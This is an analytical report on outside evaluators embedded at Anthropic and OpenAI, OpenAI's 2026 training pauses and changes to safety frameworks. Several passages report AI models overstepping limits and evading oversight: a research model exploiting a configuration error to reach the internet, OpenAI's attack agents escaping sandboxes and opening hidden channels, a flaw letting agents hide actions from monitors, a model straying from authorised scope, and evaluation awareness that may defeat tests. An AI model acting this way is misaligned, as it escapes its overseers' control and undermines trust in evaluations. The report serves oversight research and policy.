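On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would do the same. Anthropic has since given a METR team most of what Amodei described, while OpenAI has signed narrower agreements with four organisations. Both companies chose their own evaluators, and both arrangements are voluntary.

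### What Amodei and Altman promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. The first of his three steps was to embed evaluators in the companies, and it was the one step Anthropic would take on its own. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted the evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He also thought that permanent evaluators would help companies agree on common standards, because outsiders could verify what each company did.

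Before autumn 2026, the public record contained no audit of whether developers kept their commitments. An evaluator working inside a company could ask, for example, to see the quarterly updates that Anthropic promises its board in its policy.

Altman called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a good idea, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The phrase is somewhat ambiguous, since an engineer and an accountant at the same company can open different files, but most employees can at least talk to their colleagues without asking permission.

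### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

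The exception for architecture could matter most for safety, because some designs make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, subject to internal approval. METR therefore needs Anthropic's permission to check a claim that depends on the architecture.

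METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that Anthropic defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are much better than METR's terms in the spring, when Anthropic could have blocked its reviews entirely.

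Anthropic seems to have moved towards these terms during the negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR says its report will describe the limitations of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

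The embedded team also has to keep its work secret from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also prevents METR colleagues who review Anthropic's risk reports from using what the embedded team has learned.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

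Anthropic has said that an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio doesn't yet have the freedom to publish, because Anthropic holds a veto over its whole review of biological risks. The review may well contain details that would help an attacker, but that only justifies letting Anthropic redact those details. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights once the review is finished.

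### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried a more restrictive arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers' computers never left the premises. The researchers found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

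On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. In the announcement, quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI says each assessor receives "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what the evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with the staff responsible, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

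Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models, has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will spend four months studying subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions. They will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
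- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

A safety case needs evidence for such claims, and an outsider is now supposed to test them. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

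Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. Its researchers will analyse models' internals during training and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of what they learn. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the public will still depend on what it chooses to publish.

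| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, privileged information and architecture | Material relevant to the four claims, for specified models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others |
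| Duration | Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months |
| Choice of topic | Broad: risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about subversion |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | No veto; METR can criticise redactions | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
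| Payment | METR takes no payment | Unclear |

### Does OpenAI fall short of Altman's pledge?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, welcomes the agreements and considers the four assessors credible, but argues that the terms don't give them the employee-level access that Altman promised. He is right about Apollo at least. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

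Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She wants evaluators to be able to interview staff because staff can tell them what they are missing.

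Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for two days in October (an invented example). If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo can't establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's claim. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since the engineer might be wrong. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what somebody has told Apollo and may be able to guess who.

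OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

Her point is a fair defence of the individual studies. Apollo needs the training records far more than Slack to find out whether training rewarded subversion. The companies also have some reason to worry about protecting their secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

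Evaluators need broad access to find problems that nobody asked them to look for. For example, OpenAI's staff failed to act on a warning before the Hugging Face breach, and none of Apollo's four claims covers whether people act on warnings. METR's right to assess "practices" at Anthropic would cover this.

The lack of standards also doesn't explain why OpenAI offers less than Altman promised, since Anthropic had no standards to follow either and granted more access a month earlier. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to broader access. Apollo calls the pilot a first step, and has said that truly independent scrutiny needs employee-level access, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*.

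### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, while it was still negotiating with assessors, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which Balesni had also worked on.

Both men linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations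 and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang gave a different account. She wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It says an investigation found that all three had repeatedly broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said it was still committed to embedding external assessors. OpenAI signed the four agreements five weeks later, so Balesni's fear that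 it would use the dismissals to cut off METR has not come true.

OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. An employee who knows only that a colleague lost his job over his contact with METR may decide to say nothing. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outside groups, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva (2026).

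A list of approved contacts could reassure some employees that they have permission to talk. But it does not protect someone outside the list who has noticed a problem, since Apollo has to tell OpenAI if that person approaches it. The private interviews METR proposed would suit that person better.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR can afford to turn down payment from developers because its donors have become much more generous. In August, it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

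Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who criticises one company might lose future business, so the conflict of interest goes beyond who pays for a particular report. METR charges no fees but still depends on developers for access. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

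A shared fund would protect evaluators only if the companies also stopped choosing them. If ten developers paid into the fund but each still picked its own evaluator, they could all decline to rehire a strict one.

One proposal is for governments to license the evaluators. The policy non-profit Fathom calls such bodies independent verification organisations, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, includes them. In September, California's governor signed one law establishing a framework for these organisations and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws.

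### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank regulators, who place resident examiners inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work where the information is. This part of the comparison is sound, because AI developers also know their own risks better than outsiders do. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

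Evaluators inside AI companies differ from bank examiners mainly in legal power. In the United States, federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can fine the bank, order it to stop a dangerous practice and remove its managers. National banks pay for this supervision through fees, but they can't choose or dismiss their examiners. METR can criticise Anthropic in public, but it can't make the company hand over a document or halt a training run.

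METR has an advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings. Examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, so the public rarely learns what they found until a bank is in trouble. Being able to publish matters more for METR because it has no other way to put pressure on a company.

Supervisors also have to use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. Embedded evaluators could likewise find a problem in time without anyone acting on it.

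Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to the comparison because of scale. He told Global Security Mag that large banks have teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience, while six people with an employee's access will struggle to keep up with the documents. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

Anthropic's search for past incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, which gives an idea of the volume. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 12 years to read them all. METR's team will therefore have to work from samples and use AI models for much of the reading, as METR and Redwood did when they investigated the Hugging Face breach.

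### What the evaluators had published by late November

After its embedded team arrangement with Anthropic began, METR published two reviews of sections of the company's August risk report, one on misalignment on 20 October and one on automated research on 5 November. As of 23 November, METR had not attributed either review, or any other report, to the embedded team in its publication list.

METR and Redwood's public summary of the summer pilot, published on 22 October, is the closest thing to a first finding from inside OpenAI. It gives good evidence that outsiders with access to internal code can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed. OpenAI says the pilot also led to fixes.

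Apollo did not say when its four-month pilot would begin. Even if it began on the day of the announcement, it would run until mid-March 2027.

### What Google, Meta and xAI have done

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support for Amodei's proposal, but only Altman announced that his company would match the commitment on evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk's reply, "Dario is right", did not set out a policy for xAI. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the White House accord, which calls for independent evaluation.

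Google and Meta had also taken part in METR's spring study of rogue deployments. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so they had more control over publication than Anthropic now has.

Google has since tried a different way to protect secrets, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It let AVERI, the auditing organisation behind the four AI Assurance Levels, test Google's Gemini model without either side seeing the other's confidential material. Both sides first approved the code that would run the test. AVERI's encrypted questions and the model's weights then went into an enclave, a protected part of a computer, and the hardware supplied proof that the enclave was running the approved code. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

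Google therefore couldn't train Gemini on the questions or adjust its answers to them, and AVERI couldn't copy the weights. This removes one reason companies give for restricting outside testers. But AVERI's report to Google is confidential, and the test produced no safety score for Gemini.

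## Have the frameworks changed decisions, and have their commitments lasted?

Safety frameworks have led developers to add safeguards and to restrict what customers can do with a model. There is less evidence that they have made developers stop development. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after an incident. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and there is no public record that it had ever paused under that promise. Developers also weakened several other commitments when they revised their frameworks, often without explaining why.

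### Six decisions

| Decision | What the framework required | What the company did | Immediate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stricter safeguards, May 2025 | Stricter safeguards for a model that could help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction | Added filters and tighter security | The rule |
| OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity, February 2026 | Adequate safeguards before release | Released the model with extra protections | The rule |
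| OpenAI's first training pause, summer 2026 | Safeguards during development, but only for a Critical model | Stopped some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face breach, then the rule as well |
| OpenAI's first Critical rating, September 2026 | Adequate safeguards during development and before release | Restricted the model's strongest cybersecurity functions | The rule |
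| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | No published rule that OpenAI cited | Stopped training its most capable models for 11 days | A model that got online |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | Shelved a planned release | Internal tests |

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

The clearest case of a rule affecting a decision is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping with weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, as a precaution, although no accident had forced it to. Anthropic later wrote that it had developed increasingly accurate filters to comply, and that making safeguards a condition of launch had motivated a growing organisation to finish them.

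This is the company's own account, and nobody can check what it would have done without the policy. Some competitors have since added similar filters, though Anthropic's example may have influenced them. There is no public sign that the rule delayed Opus 4. Anthropic says it met the standard at reasonable cost, so the rule changed how the company released the model but didn't force it to choose between following the rule and releasing the model.

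Anthropic had also just made the security half of the standard easier to meet. Until 14 May, the standard covered threats from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, according to Anthropic's history of the policy. So when Anthropic applied the standard eight days later, it no longer had to protect the model's weights from an expert employee who decided alone to steal them. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it logged it and published a marked-up copy, so outsiders can see the change.

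### Astra and the Critical threshold

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against cyber misuse with every launch since. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for its upcoming model Astra.

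In response to that finding, OpenAI immediately began requiring its new monitoring system whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It already required the system for training and tests in which capable models used tools.

In later tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them, so that opening a file in the browser let the model run commands on the computer. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The company said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It also said that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first, and that other defenders would get access later.

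Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. This is good evidence of the fifth level of adoption, because OpenAI accepted a commercial cost and named the rule in its published explanation.

The rule still left OpenAI a lot of freedom, since the company decides when safeguards are sufficient. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1 request in 12 got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI has other filters behind them. OpenAI didn't say whether it would have held Astra back at a refusal rate of 85% or 70%. It announced in the same post that Astra was rated Critical and that it judged the safeguards sufficient. It began the release two days later, according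 to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Some of the evidence behind that judgement exists only because of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that led to the breach and surrounded them with fake targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards customers get, tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but thezvi describes Astra as already highly aware of when it is being evaluated, so it may have recognised some of the traps.

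### The August pause

OpenAI said it slowed down in the summer because of the breach and the finding about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) tied the pause to the breach, and the order of events mostly supports this. Immediately after the breach, before it had concluded that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

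The finding about Astra then gave OpenAI a reason under its own framework to keep the restrictions tight. Many Astra tests and training jobs were still on hold on 18 August because they didn't yet meet the new security standard. The breach and the rule therefore both contributed to the restrictions, but the breach came first and affected models that OpenAI had never rated Critical.

OpenAI wrote that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. This suggests that OpenAI wanted more than to look careful, since it could have done that with less delay and computing power.

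Before the breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the models its employees used and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every test in which models used tools. Afterward, the company said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. If the framework had worked as a hazard search, it would have led OpenAI to examine those tests more closely before July.

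### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It did not cite a threshold in its framework as the reason, so the pause is evidence of how the company responds to an incident, not evidence that the framework changed a decision.

During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack the environments in which it trains models. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. One of the flaws the attacks exposed was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites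 rely on.

OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It described the restart publicly on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI said in November that it keeps testing its barriers to the internet with its strongest models.

The eleven-day pause led to the discovery and repair of real holes, which matters more than its length. But there was no condition for restarting that outsiders could have read beforehand. OpenAI wrote its August requirements after it had stopped, and it doesn't appear to have published criteria for ending the September pause before the pause ended. The public learned of the restart three weeks later, when it was too late for anyone outside to question it.

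OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. In a summer pilot, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

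### The model that OpenAI held back

A week into the pause, the press reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) linked the decision to security. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributed it more specifically to tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

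In one respect this is stronger evidence than either pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned release of its main product after a test result. But it is unclear which standard the model failed. It might have been the framework, the alignment requirements OpenAI added in August, or the judgement of executives who were already dealing with an escape. OpenAI has published no record like the paint factory's entry 14 that connects the delay to a particular rule.

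OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity. thezvi notes that it is also the first OpenAI release to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI has not published the rate at which a model is allowed to stray outside its scope, so outsiders cannot check that GPT-6.2 passed the test that GPT-6.1 failed.

### How engineers change a safety requirement

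Engineers often change safety requirements, and sometimes relax them. They control these changes by recording and justifying each one and having someone independent approve it before it takes effect.

In the invented coding agent example, the company accepts one permanent loss of customer records in 100 years, and a person approves every deletion. A sales manager wants to drop the approval because it slows customers down. The engineers write down the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change, then redo the calculation. The agent attempts 4 wrong deletions a year and the backup fails 1 time in 20, so without the approver the company would lose records 4 × 1/20 = 0.2 times a year, or once every five years, which is 20 times the limit. The company must find another control, openly raise its limit or keep the approver, and whoever decides can't report to the sales manager.

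American nuclear plants must by law follow a version of this procedure. An operator can make some changes without asking the regulator, but only if a written evaluation shows, among other things, that the change would increase the frequency of accidents only minimally, if at all. It must keep records of changes to the plant until its licence ends and report them to the regulator at least every two years. It needs the regulator's approval before changing the technical specifications, which are the legal limits on how it runs the plant.

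### What Google DeepMind and xAI changed

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework, 2.0 and 3.0, and two versions of xAI's, from February and August 2025. They found that several commitments had become vaguer or optional.

| Commitment | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research | A substantial speed-up, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | A substantial speed-up from "historical rates" |
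| Google DeepMind's monitoring after release | Lists the evidence to use, such as attempts at misuse and continued testing | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" |
| Google DeepMind's internal review | Names three councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind's comparison with competitors | No provision | Can use the small amount of risk it adds to justify a release |
| xAI's outside testing of safeguards | Promised | No longer promised |
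| xAI's reports to law enforcement | Will notify immediately | "May notify" |

An outsider could have tried to measure whether progress had doubled compared with 2020–2024, but "historical rates" doesn't specify the years or the size of the increase, so two people with the same data could reach opposite conclusions. xAI's changes are simpler, since they mostly made firm promises optional.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They draw only limited conclusions from this, because a company may learn that an old commitment was badly designed, or may shorten its public document while keeping its internal practice. Google DeepMind also replaced two cybersecurity thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with a single definition. It may have had a good technical reason, which it could have explained in one sentence in a change log.

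The comparison also covers only changes that lowered the companies' scores. It leaves out additions such as the threshold for harmful manipulation that Google DeepMind introduced in version 3.0. The table therefore shows that particular promises weakened, but not that either framework became worse overall. Under an engineer's procedure, though, a new requirement for one hazard doesn't justify relaxing the requirement for another.

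### Anthropic's reasons for ending its promise to pause

Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length, so Stelling and colleagues contrast it with the unexplained changes. Besides the argument about competitors, Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy.

Anthropic found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

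Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

Finally, the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND calls this level "currently not possible" and says reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined future safeguards that were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

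The first two reasons explain why the policy failed to persuade others, but not why Anthropic had to give up its own promise. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, so uncertainty didn't stop the rule from working inside the company.

The third reason is a stronger argument for the promise than against it. A promise to stop matters most when the company can't make its model safe enough. A nuclear operator isn't allowed to run a reactor without a required safety system just because the system is too difficult to build. Anthropic's best answer is still that a competitor would carry on and might be less careful, which doesn't apply to a reactor in the same way. That answer may be right, but Anthropic could have foreseen it in 2023, when it made the promise and already had competitors.

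By the standard of the engineers' procedure, Anthropic documented its changes well and justified them fairly well. Its policy history lists every version, but it includes marked-up comparisons only for some smaller updates, not for version 3.0. Anthropic explains why the old commitments were impractical, but it doesn't estimate how much more likely a catastrophe becomes without them, which is the calculation an engineer would have to redo.

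No outside body could have rejected Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. The company's board, which includes the chief executive, approves changes, and the policy in force before the rewrite required the company only to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic has replaced some hard commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it promises to grade itself on publicly. By April 2026, it had reported meeting two of them, launching ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Such goals can keep safety work moving, as Anthropic says its old policy did, but the company can still train its next model if it misses one.

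Anthropic also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any developer can do that, with or without a framework.

### Moving the goalposts

The Future of Life Institute's panel has accused developers of moving the goalposts. The charge fits best where a company relaxed a requirement shortly before it would have had to meet it, as Anthropic did when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security requirement covered.

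The February rewrite is a less clear case. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to produce the affirmative case on misalignment that it had promised in 2025. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy, saying it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

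Anthropic wrote its original policy for dangers that did not yet exist, and such a commitment is useful only if it lasts until those dangers arise. In the company's favor, it published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6 even though the old policy didn't require one, and changing a rule openly is better than breaking it.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra counts against the charge, because the company rated the model Critical when it could have raised the threshold instead. The company's next test is its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, which it announced 11 days after first warning that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI says the new version will bring its safeguards for training and release together, which could make the framework stricter. It had apparently not published a finished version by late November.

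OpenAI has at least written down a procedure for such changes, in a chapter of its *Frontier Governance Framework* on updating and approving the framework. There is some doubt about who will do this work, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies. A marked-up comparison of the new version with the old one would show whether Astra would still count as Critical and whether OpenAI would still have to protect against it during training.

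## Was safety engineering the cause of the changes?

Developers took ideas and vocabulary from safety engineering, but there is little evidence that it was the main reason they changed their practices. OpenAI made its largest known changes of 2026 after its own agents broke into another company's systems. Developers wrote some of their documents because of laws, and they took many of their working controls from information security.

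Suppose the owners of the paint factory fit a second vapour alarm in May. They might have done so because the hazard register listed the first alarm as unreliable, because a new law required two alarms, or because a similar factory burned down in April. Before crediting the register, an outsider would want to see that it listed the need for a second alarm, that a safety engineer had the power to insist on one, and that the owners decided to fit it before the law and the fire.

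### Credit given to the discipline

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 is the best evidence that safety engineering had some influence of its own. In it, the company credited safety case methods and other high-consequence industries as influences, nine months before the EU published its Code of Practice and almost a year before California passed Senate Bill 53. About two weeks before the policy came out, California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill that would have made safety plans compulsory. Anthropic had already signed the Seoul commitments, but those didn't mention safety cases, so they don't explain why it borrowed that method.

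OpenAI's 2022 hazard analysis of Codex, led by a safety engineer, was even earlier, but the company has published nothing similar for its later models.

Even in October 2024, some of Anthropic's changes came from a year of running its own policy rather than from safety engineering. For example, the company doubled the interval between its tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's explanation that the old schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of better testing.

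### Whom the companies tried to hire

Around the same time, Anthropic advertised for a *Safety Cases Manager, Responsible Scaling Team, London*. It wrote that it expected valuable insights from systems safety, aerospace, nuclear security and other fields, and that it would build a team to bring them in. It asked for at least four years of technical work and strong project management, but not for experience in any of those fields. The duties included planning safeguards and standardising safety reviews, but Anthropic mentioned safety cases only in the job title.

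A later job advertisement, Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, probably dates from 2026, since its description of the policy matches version 3.0. Anthropic wanted "a pragmatic generalist" to balance reducing catastrophic risks against staying at the frontier of AI development. Safety engineers also weigh safety against other goals, but normally within a limit that the project's managers can't change.

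Anthropic has also looked for specialists in particular dangers. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings in July for work on preventing misuse, including analysts for explosives, nuclear weapons and cybercrime. A nuclear weapons analyst can recognise a dangerous question about uranium that a safety engineer might miss, but the job doesn't require examining how several safeguards could fail together.

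OpenAI's advertisements for work on frontier models likewise draw mainly on security and AI research. For one post, OpenAI wanted experience of threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking, gained in fields such as security, national security or safety. For another, it wanted researchers to develop safeguards using interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and alignment. The duties of OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* include tracking "risk tables" before launches. OpenAI may therefore keep something like a hazard register, but outsiders can't tell whether its entries have owners or can delay a launch.

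OpenAI has advertised for a conventional safety engineer, but to work on its robots. The *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* would analyse hazards from the earliest stages of development, write safety cases and prepare for certification. OpenAI prefers candidates who know standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions.

OpenAI therefore knows what safety engineers do and will pay well for one, so ignorance of the discipline is a poor explanation for why it treats its robots and its frontier models differently. Robots have established safety methods, but also product standards and regulators, and the comparison doesn't show which of these led OpenAI to advertise the post. Even for the robotics post, OpenAI wants someone who enjoys influencing engineers "without direct authority".

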